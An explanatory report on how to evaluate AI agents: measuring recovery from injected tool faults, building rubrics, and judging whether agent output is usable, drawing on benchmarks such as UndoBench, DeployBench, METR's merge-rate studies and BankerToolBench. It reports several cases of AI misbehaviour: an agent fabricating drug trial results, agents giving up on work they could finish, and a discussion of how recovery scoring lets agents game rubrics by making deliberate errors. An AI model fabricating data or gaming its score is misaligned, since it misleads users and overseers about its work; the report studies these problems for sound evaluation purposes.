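An agent that can't do a task under normal conditions will also fail it when a tool breaks, and that failure says nothing about its ability to recover. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, deal with this by running every task in pairs. The two runs have the same settings and random seed, but the researchers inject a fault into one of them. For each pair, let *C* be 1 if the agent completes the normal run and *F* be 1 if it completes the faulty one, and let each be 0 otherwise. Then:

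conditional recovery rate = pairs with *C* = 1 and *F* = 1 / pairs with *C* = 1

In the main experiment, two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, completed 83.54% of the normal runs. Their conditional recovery rate was 46.72%. The rate over all 2,880 pairs was lower, at 39.03%, because it also counted pairs in which the agent failed the normal run.

The choice of rate can change which agent looks better. Here are invented results for two agents on the same 100 tasks:

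| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed normally | 90 | 50 |
| Of those, also completed with a fault | 45 | 40 |
| Recovery over all 100 tasks | 45% | 40% |
| Conditional recovery rate | 50% | 80% |

Agent A completes more tasks under faults, but B recovers more reliably on the tasks it can do. This doesn't show that B is better at recovering, because its 50 tasks may be the easy ones. If A can also do those 50 and recovers on 42 of them, its rate on the shared tasks is 84%, compared with 80% for B. A fair comparison therefore uses conditional rates on a shared set of tasks. An evaluator should also report how many tasks each rate is based on, since the rate is undefined for an agent that completes nothing normally. That happened on one storage task, which neither Llama model ever completed.

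Training results also suggest that the ability to recover from errors is partly separate from the ability to do ordinary tasks. When Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on clean demonstrations, its success on ordinary tasks rose from 9.2% to 13.8%, but its unaided recovery rate stayed at 0.35%. Training on examples of recovery raised the recovery rate to 10.3% and ordinary success to 24.5%. Among the six original agents, though, those that did better on ordinary tasks generally recovered more often.

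A conditional rate also depends on when the fault occurs. In Sah and colleagues' main experiment, the tool carried out the agent's request but the confirmation never arrived. If an agent renews a $1,200 subscription, gets no confirmation and tries again, it may charge the customer twice. With software that repeated failed calls, 53.33% of the runs with a fault produced a duplicate effect. In a later experiment with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, the same software recovered in 78.44% of cases when the fault occurred before the tool had changed anything, but in only 21.48% when it occurred after the change.

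An agent's recovery score also depends on the services it uses. Sah and colleagues gave requests an identifier that a service could use to ignore repeats, but only some of their simulated services did so. The two newer models had a conditional recovery rate of 33.20% in this setup and 97.24% when every service ignored repeats. The models were the same, so the low score came mostly from the services. To compare agents, an evaluator has to keep the services and the retry software the same for all of them.

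### Criteria for the next move

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *DeployBench*, examined what agents do immediately after a command fails. Five models attempted 51 tasks, each of which was to install the software from a published research project on a new cloud machine. The researchers gave each failed command one label according to the agent's next few actions:

| Label | What the agent does next | Share in successful runs | Share in failed runs |
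|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Reads logs, code or documentation | 30.5% | 22.3% |
| Adapt | Changes the command, settings or software version | 22.5% | 14.1% |
| Loop | Keeps waiting, or keeps failing without a meaningful change | 41.0% | 56.9% |
| Give up | Stops or writes its final report | 3.9% | 5.6% |
| Other | Repeats the command exactly, or does something else | 2.2% | 1.2% |

Agents inspected and adapted more often in successful runs, so these labels are a reasonable starting point for criteria. However, Gemini-3.1-Pro dominates the totals, with 1,748 of the 2,809 failed commands and 1,294 of the 1,525 loops, and it failed 37 of its 51 tasks. Many of its loops began when the software stopped waiting for a slow command, so a loop doesn't always mean that the agent was stubbornly repeating a mistake. Responses to failed commands also varied by model. GPT-5.3-Codex inspected something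 after 136 of its 189 failed commands, while Grok-4.20 gave up after 70 of its 192.

None of these responses is right for every error. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, match the response to the error: an agent should repeat a call after a temporary failure, correct a call that contains a fixable mistake, and stop and tell the user when it can't solve the problem. They treat some errors, such as a missing file, as ambiguous, because the right response depends on the context. Combining their scheme with the DeployBench labels gives criteria like these:

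| What went wrong | Criterion | What would fail |
|---|---|---|
| A server is briefly overloaded | The agent waits, then repeats the call | It gives up after one attempt |
| A required package is missing | It installs the package and runs the command again | It runs the same command three more times |
| The agent lacks permission | It stops and tells the user what access it needs | It keeps trying, or looks for a way around the restriction |
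| A payment returns no confirmation | It checks whether the payment went through before trying again | It pays twice |
| The cause is unclear | It reads the logs, and its next change addresses what it found | It reads the logs and then ignores them |

The payment criterion has some support from Sah and colleagues. On four tasks where the confirmation was lost, software that checked before retrying had a conditional recovery rate of 75.00%, compared with 43.13% for software that retried without checking. The wording of the last criterion matters because Wang and colleagues apply the "inspect" label if an agent reads a relevant file within its next three actions, whether or not it uses what it learns.

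### How advice and error messages change the result

*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested whether advice helps agents recover more often. The agents had to read files, create an issue in GitLab (a service for managing software projects), write a report and check the result. Gupta injected faults such as rate limits, which temporarily block further requests. If an agent tried to finish with required steps missing, it received one of two messages. One listed the unfinished steps and gave advice, while the other neutrally invited the agent to take another turn. Comparing the two separates the effect of the advice from that of an extra chance.

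Advice changed the success rate by −8.33 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 0.00 for GPT-4.1 mini and +1.06 for GPT-4.1. Missing results leave the last two comparisons inconclusive. In 20 pairs, GPT-4o mini succeeded with the neutral message and failed with the advice. All 20 involved rate limits of one or five seconds. After receiving the advice, the agent stopped calling tools and reported that it couldn't finish, although it only had to wait. The advice ended with an instruction to report the task incomplete if a required step remained blocked. That instruction may well have caused the failures, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the rest of the message.

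The model's age doesn't explain the result, because the advice lowered success by 7.91 points in a separate experiment with the newer GPT-6.1 Sol. Gupta then revised the recovery policy and added information that the fault had hidden from the agent, such as the number of an issue the agent had already created. On six new but related tasks, these changes raised the share of GPT-4o mini's runs that ended in the correct state by about 10 points. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did not improve with the revised advice because they already completed every recoverable case that had a result.

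In another of Gupta's conditions, the agent lost its permissions partway through and could not finish the task no matter what it did. Stopping and explaining the problem may be the best response there, but an agent that does this gets no credit if the recovery rate counts only completed tasks. A rubric therefore needs a separate criterion for stopping appropriately.

The position of an error message can change how an agent responds. Woo and colleagues varied this position in tests of 13 open models. When they left a temporary error in the tool's output, five of the six models in their first experiment retried the call in at most 37% of cases. When they removed the failed call and described the error in a note attached to the user's request, the same five almost always responded correctly.

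That arrangement had a serious drawback for two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. When the researchers left an unrecoverable error in place, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases. It stopped in only 2% when they removed the failed call and attached a note with advice to the user's request, but in 100% when they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message after it. Across the other models, the average difference between the last two arrangements was close to zero, and Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse with the new message, so neither arrangement is best for every model.

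The better arrangement also helped agents complete more tasks on the ToolMaze benchmark. Success after explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. The arrangement made no measurable difference on a second benchmark, Loud/Quiet. An evaluator comparing two agents should therefore deliver errors and advice to both in the same way. Otherwise a difference in recovery scores may come from the software around the models.

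### Credit for making mistakes

Rewarding recovery may give agents a reason to make mistakes. Suppose a rubric has 10 points for the work and 3 for recovering from an error, and the grader drops the recovery criterion if nothing goes wrong. An agent that earns 8 points for its work and makes no errors scores 8/10, or 0.80. If it makes a harmless typing error and corrects it, it scores 11/13, or 0.85. Any agent whose work earns less than full marks can raise its score this way. Keeping the recovery criterion in every run would be worse, because an agent that made no errors could never score more than 10/13.

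Recovery rates have the same weakness. An agent that makes two serious errors and fixes one has a recovery rate of 50%. If it also makes ten trivial errors and fixes them all, its rate rises to 92%, even though one serious error remains. Making and fixing the same trivial error ten times would raise the rate just as much under the ReInBench method, which counts an error that returns after a repair as a new one.

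Evaluators can apply recovery criteria only to faults that they injected or that arose outside the agent's control. The agent then has no reason to create an error, since its own mistakes earn no recovery points. The fault experiments of Sah and colleagues meet this condition. The restarts of Hu and colleagues also meet it because, although the errors are the agents' own, they are already in place when scoring begins, so an agent can't gain by adding more.

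This rule works well for injected faults but is harder to apply to ordinary runs. An agent can trigger a rate limit, which looks like an outside fault, by sending hundreds of unnecessary requests. The grader therefore has to check what led up to the fault as well as the error message. The rule also leaves out agents' own mistakes, which caused all 619 failures in OS-RecoveryEval.

Repairing those mistakes doesn't need a bonus, because the ordinary criteria already reward it. An agent that enters the wrong price and then fixes it gets the same points for a correct price as an agent that got it right the first time, and it would lose those points if it left the error in place. The evaluator can still record how the agent found and repaired the mistake, without adding that to the score.

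An evaluator might also want a clean run to score higher than a repaired one. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, define a measure that does this by subtracting a penalty for corrective work:

cost-sensitive recovery = success rate − *λ* × share of steps spent on corrective calls

The evaluator chooses *λ*, the weight of the penalty. With *λ* = 0.5, an agent that always succeeds but spends 20% of its steps on corrections scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.9, while one that always succeeds without corrections scores 1. The penalty removes the reward for deliberate errors, but it also lowers an agent's score for repeating a call after a server failure that the agent didn't cause. Counting only corrections of the agent's own mistakes would be fairer.

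The arithmetic creates an incentive, but none of these experiments tested whether agents would learn to act on it. Training by imitation carries a related risk, because a model that copies a whole run containing a mistake and its repair may learn the mistake too. Hu and colleagues avoided this by giving Qwen3.5-35B-A3B the faulty history as context and training it to reproduce only the steps that repaired the error.

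## Scoring the usefulness of the output

An agent can recover from every error and still deliver work that its user has to redo. In one BankerToolBench run, an agent using GPT-5.4 had to build an Excel model of Datadog buying PagerDuty, with three ways of paying for the deal. It did the calculations in a Python script and put only the results in the workbook. As Lau and colleagues point out, if a banker changed the purchase price, no other figures would update. The workbook scored 22 out of 100.

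Usefulness comes in degrees, depending on what the recipient can already do with the deliverable and how much work remains. If the figures in the Datadog workbook are right, a banker can read them off, but anyone who wants to test another price has to rebuild the model. Researchers measure usefulness in four main ways:

| Measure | Question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert acceptance | Would the person responsible for the work take it as it is? | Experts disagree, and a refusal doesn't show how much work remains |
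| Blind comparison with human work | Do experts prefer it to a professional's version without knowing which is which? | The preferred version may still need fixing |
| Rubric criteria | Does it meet a list of professional standards? | A high score can hide a serious flaw |
| Effects in actual use | Do people finish more work, or better work? | Many other things affect how much people finish |

### Whether an expert would accept the work

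METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared an agent's test results with whether experts would accept its code. In METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, the agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted 18 real issues from two open-source projects. Its code passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the changes by hand and found none that a project could merge (add to its main code) without further work. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't implement the core function correctly.

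That was a small sample, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects. In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The changes addressed issues from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Since even good work often failed this review, METR adjusted the AI results:

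adjusted merge rate = merge rate for AI changes / merge rate for human changes

Suppose an agent's code passes the tests on 70% of issues, and maintainers would merge it on 34%. The adjusted merge rate is 34/68, or 50%, so the gap between the pass rate and the merge rate shrinks from 36 points to 20. In the real results, the gap averaged 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

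The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI changes as often as good human ones. Some maintainers may also have recognised the human changes and accepted them more readily, which would make the 68% slightly too high and the adjusted AI rates slightly too low.

Maintainers rejected changes for reasons ranging from poor style to code that didn't fix the problem. A style problem might take only a minute to fix, so METR also asked how close each change was to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes were at least 80% of the way there, which suggests that many of the human rejections were for minor problems. When METR counted AI changes that were more than 80% of the way there as successes, it still found a large gap between the test results and the maintainers' judgments, so minor problems can't explain most of the gap.

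METR doesn't claim that agents can't pass review. Each agent had one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise a change after the maintainer's comments. Better prompting might also fix many of the style problems. The study covers only 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues, and its newest model is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, so the 24-point gap may be quite different for current models.

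### Comparison with a professional's work

The 68% figure shows why it helps to judge human work in the same way. OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, does this with tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and mechanical engineering. An expert in the occupation compares two deliverables for the same request, one by a professional and one by a model, and decides which is better without knowing who made which. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the expert prefers its work. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best when GDPval launched, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.

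Hiding the source keeps experts from marking work down because a machine made it, but it doesn't ensure that they look closely. Lau and colleagues ran their own blind comparison, in which bankers chose between deliverables from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When the bankers had a preference, it matched the rubric scores in 82.6% of cases for accuracy but only 51.7% for formatting, about what chance would give. Many bankers later acknowledged forgetting to check whether the key values in a workbook were live formulas. A banker could therefore have preferred a workbook with the same fault as the Datadog model.

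Beating a professional's work in a comparison also doesn't show that the AI's work is ready to use, because the professional's may have been poor. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, requires the AI's work to be both as good as the professional's and acceptable to a client. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on Upwork and include designing a ring, animating an advertisement and drawing a floor plan. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours.

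In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a reviewer compares the AI's deliverable with a professional's, which serves as the reference, knowing which is which. The reviewer gives 1 if the AI's work fails, 2 if it satisfies the client's brief at least as well as the reference and "a reasonable client" would accept it, and 3 if it is better than that. Three reviewers judge each project and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive a 2 or a 3.

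Applying this standard requires inspecting the output closely. One project called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows that it came from an image generator. The actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work, then found the model unusable for changing the design.

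### Criteria for professional standards

A rubric can list the checks that experts forget, and it shows what is wrong with a rejected deliverable. BankerToolBench has 100 tasks, which took bankers five hours on average and up to 21. Its builders based the tasks on surveys and interviews about the work that junior bankers do most and value most. To find out what the rubrics should cover, they first had bankers critique each other's deliverables and the AI's without any fixed criteria. The bankers settled on six categories:

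| Category | What the criteria cover |
|---|---|
| Technical correctness | The method, the workings of the financial model and the key figures |
| Client readiness and presentation | Layout, terminology, colour coding and polish |
| Instruction following | The files, assumptions and constraints that the request specified |
| Transparency and auditability | Where the data came from and which assumptions the agent made |
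| Internal consistency | Whether names, numbers and formulas match across files and slides |
| Risk and compliance | Risks, caveats and legal disclaimers |

Technical correctness has the greatest target weight. One agent failed on correctness by adding $75 million of cost savings to a company's revenue instead of subtracting it from its expenses. Another gave a company's revenue as $189.5 billion on one slide and $201.0 billion on the next.

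Scoring by category also helps distinguish finished work from work that only looks finished. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest for client readiness, yet most of the key values in its spreadsheets were typed numbers rather than formulas. GPT-5.4 scored highest for instruction following, consistency and transparency.

GPT-5.4 had the best overall score in April 2026, meeting just over half of the criteria. To find out what such scores meant in practice, 21 bankers made 172 ratings of work by GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. They rated how close each deliverable was to something they would send to a senior colleague, from 1 (unusable) to 5 (ready to send unchanged), and gave none of them a 5.

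Lau and colleagues then used these ratings to choose a pass mark. They counted a deliverable as acceptable if it received a 4 (needs light edits) or a 5, and compared possible score thresholds using the relative risk:

relative risk = share acceptable at or above the threshold / share acceptable below it

The best threshold was a score of 80%. Deliverables that reached it were 3.35 times as likely to be acceptable as those that didn't. GPT-5.4 reached the threshold on 16% of tasks, and on 13% it did so in all three attempts.

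Some of the 16% of GPT-5.4's deliverables that scored above the threshold may have needed more than light edits. If bankers accepted 10% of the work below the threshold, for example, a relative risk of 3.35 means they accepted only 33.5% of the work above it. Lau and colleagues also chose the threshold that worked best on these ratings, so it would probably work less well on new ones.

They defend the threshold by comparing it with a second banker's opinion. When one banker found a deliverable acceptable, another was 3.68 times as likely to agree, and the score predicted a banker's view almost as well as another banker did. But the bankers often disagreed: when one gave a favourable rating, the two gave the same rating well under half the time. Matching a second banker is therefore a modest achievement, and an evaluator who relies on one expert's acceptance can expect another expert to disagree.

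### How agents stood in late 2026

Newer models have done much better on some of these measures, but clients and employers would still reject most of their work. The table gives the best published results on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Standard | Best result | Model | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankerToolBench | A score of 80% or more | 16% of tasks | GPT-5.4 | April 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | As good as the professional's work and acceptable to a client | 15.8% of projects | Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 |
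| Epoch's work tasks | Average rubric score | 65% | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 |
| DAYJOB: Tax | At least 95% of criteria met | 10.8% of attempts | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | October 2026 |

The best result on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% when the benchmark launched in late 2025. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, both well behind Fable 5. Part of the rise comes from how the evaluators ran the agents. The original agents had a budget of $30 per project, while the newer ones had $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The newer agents also had more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this criticism improved the results.

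The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the test covered six models and 11 tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models averaged 65%, judged by the standards they apply to human work. A later round included newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch's standard for an employee. As with the bankers, a model could satisfy much of the rubric without producing work that its employer would accept.

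*DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark from Surge AI, which sells AI training data, sets a higher pass mark. Agents handle 50 tax assignments using records that include draft returns, payroll files and a photographed handwritten receipt. Even a 95% threshold may not make the work safe to send. Lau and colleagues note that a banking deliverable can score above 95% and still not be ready for a client.

GDPval's ratings are harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* uses 220 of its tasks and converts blind pairwise comparisons into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on version 2. Under the usual Elo formula, Sol would win about 56% of direct comparisons:

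1 / (1 + 10^(−45/400)) ≈ 0.56

That is a small lead, and it only shows how the two models compare with each other. Both could be better or worse than most professionals. GPT-6 Astra also took 24 turns per task, compared with Sol's 45, so it may have produced slightly weaker work with much less effort.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to accompany real usefulness. But they consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that agents could take over a whole profession. The Remote Labor Index, for instance, excludes projects that involve dealing directly with a client.

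### The time it takes to check and fix

A rejected deliverable may still save time if someone can fix it quickly. METR estimated that its four test-passing changes from 2025 would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, and at least 15 minutes each. The original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on the issues, so about a third of the work remained. The average estimated fix time across all 15 changes was 42 minutes.

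These estimates are rough and probably low. METR's reviewers could compare each change with the finished human solution, while a maintainer would have to work out what was wrong without one. Finding a fault can take far longer than fixing it. In one banking task, an agent had to compare several drugs and couldn't find a source for one of them, eblasakimab. It made up specific trial results and put them in the presentation. Deleting them would take seconds, but a banker would first have to check the figures against their sources, even the ones that looked plausible.

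Whether an agent saves time therefore depends on how long its work takes to check. Let *h* be the time a person needs to do the task alone, *c* the time to brief the agent and check its deliverable, and *p* the chance that the deliverable is usable. If the person throws away unusable work and starts again, then:

expected time with the agent = *c* + (1 − *p*) × *h*

Suppose a project would take a person *h* hours, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and briefing the agent and checking its work take *c* hours. The agent saves time on average if *c* is less than *p* × *h*. With an 11.5-hour project and a 15.8% chance of success, briefing and checking have to take less than 1.8 hours. That may be easy for a logo and much harder for an architectural plan. The calculation uses the same chance of success for long and short projects, which is reasonable here because the Center for AI Safety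 found that success did not fall as human completion time rose. It leaves out the agent's fee and any time saved by reusing parts of a failed deliverable.

The Remote Labor Index also reports cost savings, and counts a failed project as a saving of zero. But if the client spends an hour discovering the failure, the saving should be negative, because the client has lost that hour and still needs someone to do the work. An evaluator could measure checking and editing time directly by timing the intended recipient as they finish the job.

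Asking the recipient takes less effort. In Lau and colleagues' study, bankers rated the AI's output for readiness and also said whether they would work from it or start from scratch, and how likely a bad outcome would be if they submitted it unchanged. The last two answers can differ, since a draft with a dangerous error may still be worth editing, while a harmless one may be so badly organised that starting again is quicker.

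People can also reduce the editing by putting more work into the request. When bankers added background knowledge and formatting guidance to their prompts, the agents' scores improved. They wouldn't normally have to give a colleague these instructions, so the time spent writing them belongs in *c*. Writing them is more worthwhile for a task that comes up every week, since the banker can reuse them.

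### Effects in actual use

People don't always save the time that these calculations suggest. METR's 18 issues came from its randomised trial of experienced open-source developers, which found that AI tools slowed them down. Yet METR estimated that even the agent's changes that failed the tests would have taken less time to fix than the issues had taken to solve. The trial and the estimates aren't directly comparable, because the developers worked alongside the AI while the agent worked alone. Still, the contrast is a good reason to time people at work before relying on estimates of editing time. The trial used tools from early 2025, so its result may not hold for current agents.

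Experts' estimates of usefulness can also be too optimistic or too pessimistic. In Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026), Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI, who works on the Remote Labor Index, suggests that an agent might cut a 30-minute task to 10 minutes if a person still reviews the work. She gave this as an illustration, without a measurement. She also said in June 2026 that she didn't expect a rapid jump in automation rates, but the best rate rose from 4.17% to 15.8% the following month.

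More output doesn't necessarily mean more finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. The 180% figure is an upper end, so the typical gap may be smaller. The gap could arise because code waits longer for review and testing, because each release contains more code, or because some of the extra code has little value. Each explanation would mean something different for an agent's usefulness. If review is the bottleneck, a team would gain more from code that is easier to check than from more code.

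A rubric for a single deliverable can't capture how an agent affects the total work a task requires. A company could measure this by randomly assigning similar tasks to people with and without an agent, then comparing the total time until someone accepts the work, including reviewers' time. It should also count corrections made in the following weeks, because a fault that reviewers miss creates work later.

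### Who decides what is useful

The people affected by a piece of work often want different things from it. Someone who reports a software bug wants it fixed. A maintainer also has to read and modify the fix for years, and may reject one that works for the person who reported the bug. METR notes that its two projects from 2025 have unusually high standards for documentation and testing, and that agents may do better on projects that need less of both.

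Recipients can also be satisfied with inadequate work. In an example from Surge AI, Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Either date preserves a tax exclusion of up to $250,000, and the agent correctly says so. But she would lose the exclusion if the sale slipped past August 2027, because she would no longer have lived there for two of the previous five years. An agent using OpenAI's Astra never mentioned this deadline in five attempts, while one using Claude Opus mentioned it every time. Anna might be equally happy with either answer, since she doesn't know about the deadline.

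For this reason, the recipient should decide what the work is for, and an expert should decide what it needs in order to serve that purpose safely. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent for a sales forecast to take to a bank that is considering a loan. An invented set of criteria might be:

| Criterion | Who can judge it | What would fail |
|---|---|---|
| The owner can change the expected growth rate and see the totals update | The owner, by trying it | The totals are typed numbers |
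| The forecast includes everything the bank asks for | The bank's loan officer | It leaves out the monthly cash balance |
| It points out any month in which the shop would run out of money | An accountant | The shortfall is visible only in a hidden column |
| The owner can explain each main assumption to the bank | The owner, after reading it | The growth rate has no stated source |
| It needs no more than 15 minutes of corrections | The accountant, by making them | Several costs are in the wrong month |

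The time limit is a judgment about how much time the owner has, and someone with a meeting in ten minutes would need a stricter one. The cash shortfall is a good candidate for a gate because an owner could put up with an awkward layout, but might take out a loan the shop can't repay if the forecast hides the month when its money runs out.

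## How rubrics are written and tested

Somebody has to write criteria like the ones for the sales forecast, and test them before anyone relies on the scores. Suppose a charity wants an agent to copy each week's donations from a bank file into its donor database and email the receipts. An evaluator could build the rubric in eight steps:

1. State what the rubric should measure. Here it is whether the charity ends up with correct records and knows about anything the agent left undone.
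2. Collect good and bad runs from several agents, and some weeks of the same work by staff.
3. Draft criteria and compare them with those runs.
4. Remove overlaps, so that one mistake costs points only once.
5. Set the weights and decide which criteria are gates.
6. Have several graders score the same runs independently.
7. Revise the criteria they disagreed about, and try again.
8. Freeze the rubric before scoring the agents it will compare.

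*RubricCraft* (2026) uses an invented spreadsheet task to show why the evaluator needs a variety of runs. A user asks for a Total column on one sheet and no changes to the others. The rubric requires the column, correct sums and unmodified other sheets, but three runs reveal gaps. One agent writes formulas, a second pastes in the same totals as fixed numbers, and a third writes formulas but restyles a header on another sheet. The rubric gives the first two the same score, although the second agent's totals won't update if the data changes. It also leaves the grader to guess whether a restyled header counts as a modification.

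An evaluator can make overlaps easier to find by limiting each criterion to one fact. *GameRecreationBench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can recreate games, uses facts that a player can observe. For the number puzzle 2048, it has separate criteria for moving tiles, merging them, adding new ones and keeping score. A fault that would affect several criteria counts against only one.

Rubric writers need to take similar care with weights when some mistakes are much worse than others. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), in which agents summarise clinical evidence, deducts 6 points for a made-up citation, more than the 5 an agent can earn for getting both the direction and the size of a treatment's effect right.

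### Making a vague criterion checkable

A first draft for the charity might include "handles errors well". One grader could give credit for a retry after the database timed out, while another could deduct points because the retry entered the donation twice. The evaluator can fix this by listing the errors in the collected runs and deciding what a good result would have been for each:

| Error in a collected run | Checkable criterion | Where the grader looks |
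|---|---|---|
| The database timed out while saving a $50 donation | Each donation the agent entered matches one in the bank file, and each one in the file appears exactly once | The bank file and the final database |
| A donor's name matched two people | The agent leaves the donation unassigned and asks staff whose it is | The database and the agent's message |
| The email service rejected an address | The report names the donor who did not get a receipt | The email log and the report |

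The last two apply only if the error occurs. The table can't list every possible error, so the rubric also needs a general criterion, such as "the report lists every donation or receipt that still needs attention".

The first criterion specifies what the database should contain. If it only prohibited duplicates, an agent that entered nothing would pass. *Rubricon* (2026), a method for generating and refining rubrics, removes many prohibitions for this reason. For example, it would replace "Does not fabricate data" with a requirement to use particular values from the request in the calculation. It keeps necessary safety criteria and prohibitions that have no sensible positive equivalent.

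Even a precise criterion may need a note for the grader. *sudo L7* (2026) has 1,287 criteria for 60 software tasks, nearly all with instructions on how to apply them. The task's author also gives the grader relevant facts about the code, with file names and line numbers. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), which tests agents on professional workbooks, gives its grader instructions for handling equivalent wording, extra content, criteria with several parts and conditions that never arose.

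### Criteria from experts

Experts can write criteria from their own experience, as the bankers did for BankerToolBench. *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for 203 research tasks in English and Chinese, on subjects such as company competitors and government data. Experts turned requests from crowd workers into full tasks, then wrote 4,014 criteria, or about 20 per task. The criteria included the expected values, units and dates, so the grader wouldn't have to search the web.

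Each criterion has four labels as well as its text:

| Field | Possible values | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Objective or subjective | Whether the grader can check a fact or has to judge a preference |
| Necessity | Explicit or implicit | Whether the user asked for it or the task reasonably implies it |
| Priority | Must-have or nice-to-have | Whether the report needs it or merely benefits from it |
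| Weight | 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1 | How much it counts towards the score |

For example, if a user asks which of two electric cars is cheaper to run, a criterion requiring the report to state the electricity price it used would be objective but implicit. The "implicit" label shows reviewers which requirements someone should be able to justify. The grader also sees the must-have label, but only the weight is used to calculate the score, so a report can miss a must-have criterion and still score well. Evaluators who want a missed must-have criterion to fail the report have to add that rule themselves.

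To test the criteria, two or three experts applied 402 of them to 20 reports, each on a different task. They initially disagreed about 65 of the 402, and Cohen's kappa averaged 0.715. In a separate study, the benchmark's ranking of agents was close to people's ranking (rank correlation 0.89). These results show that experts can apply the criteria fairly consistently, but they don't show that the criteria cover everything important.

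The main drawback is the annotation time, which came to more than 4,500 hours, or about 22 hours per task. The experts also influenced the benchmark's difficulty by checking low-scoring tasks for flaws and tightening tasks that were too easy. The best score, 63.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore partly reflects how demanding they chose to be.

### Criteria from professional documents

Experts may forget to write down what they do by habit. For example, analysts who publish research for investors always include a section on risks, even though nobody asks for one. To find such habits in finished work, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,723 public documents from China's financial industry for their August benchmark, *FinProBench*, with at least 20 for each of 57 occupations. A model describes the qualities of each document, keeps those found in at least 60% of the documents for an occupation,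 and turns them into weighted criteria.

Criteria must refer to something observable. The researchers exclude "the analysis is deep and thorough", but allow a criterion worth up to 4 points for listing four named measures of risk and return. The finished rubrics have 38 to 49 criteria. About 65% come from the occupation's shared list, and the model writes the rest for each task. The researchers estimate that this cuts the work per task from about four hours to 35 minutes.

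To test whether the documents helped, the researchers set aside other documents, extracted standards from them, and measured how many each rubric covered. In 27 specialised occupations, the document-based rubrics covered 99.1% of the standards, while rubrics that a model wrote from the prompt alone covered 78.0%. In 30 more conventional occupations, the figures were 90.7% and 89.2%, so collecting documents for those occupations may not be worth the effort.

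Four models from different companies then graded 20 tasks. Their agreement was 0.76 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders. No independent practitioners took part, so the models could have agreed on requirements that a practitioner would reject. Public documents may also poorly represent occupations whose work is mostly private.

### When professional work misses a quarter of the points

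For each task, the models graded a real professional's document alongside the work of three agents:

| Producer | Tasks with the highest score | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human professional | 8 of 20 | 73.7 | 68.5 to 78.9 |
| Claude Code | 7 of 20 | 69.6 | 62.7 to 76.6 |
| Codex | 3 of 20 | 70.3 | 64.4 to 76.2 |
| Qoder | 2 of 20 | 70.2 | 65.6 to 74.7 |

The confidence intervals overlap, so the human lead could disappear on a different set of 20 tasks. Using the full rubric for each task would almost guarantee a human win because it draws on the professional's own document, so the researchers used only the criteria derived from other documents of the same type.

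The professionals still missed 26 of the 100 points. The 60% rule could explain much of this, because a standard can enter the rubric even if 40% of professional documents don't meet it. If an average of 75% of professional documents met each standard, and all standards had equal weight, the average professional document would score 75.

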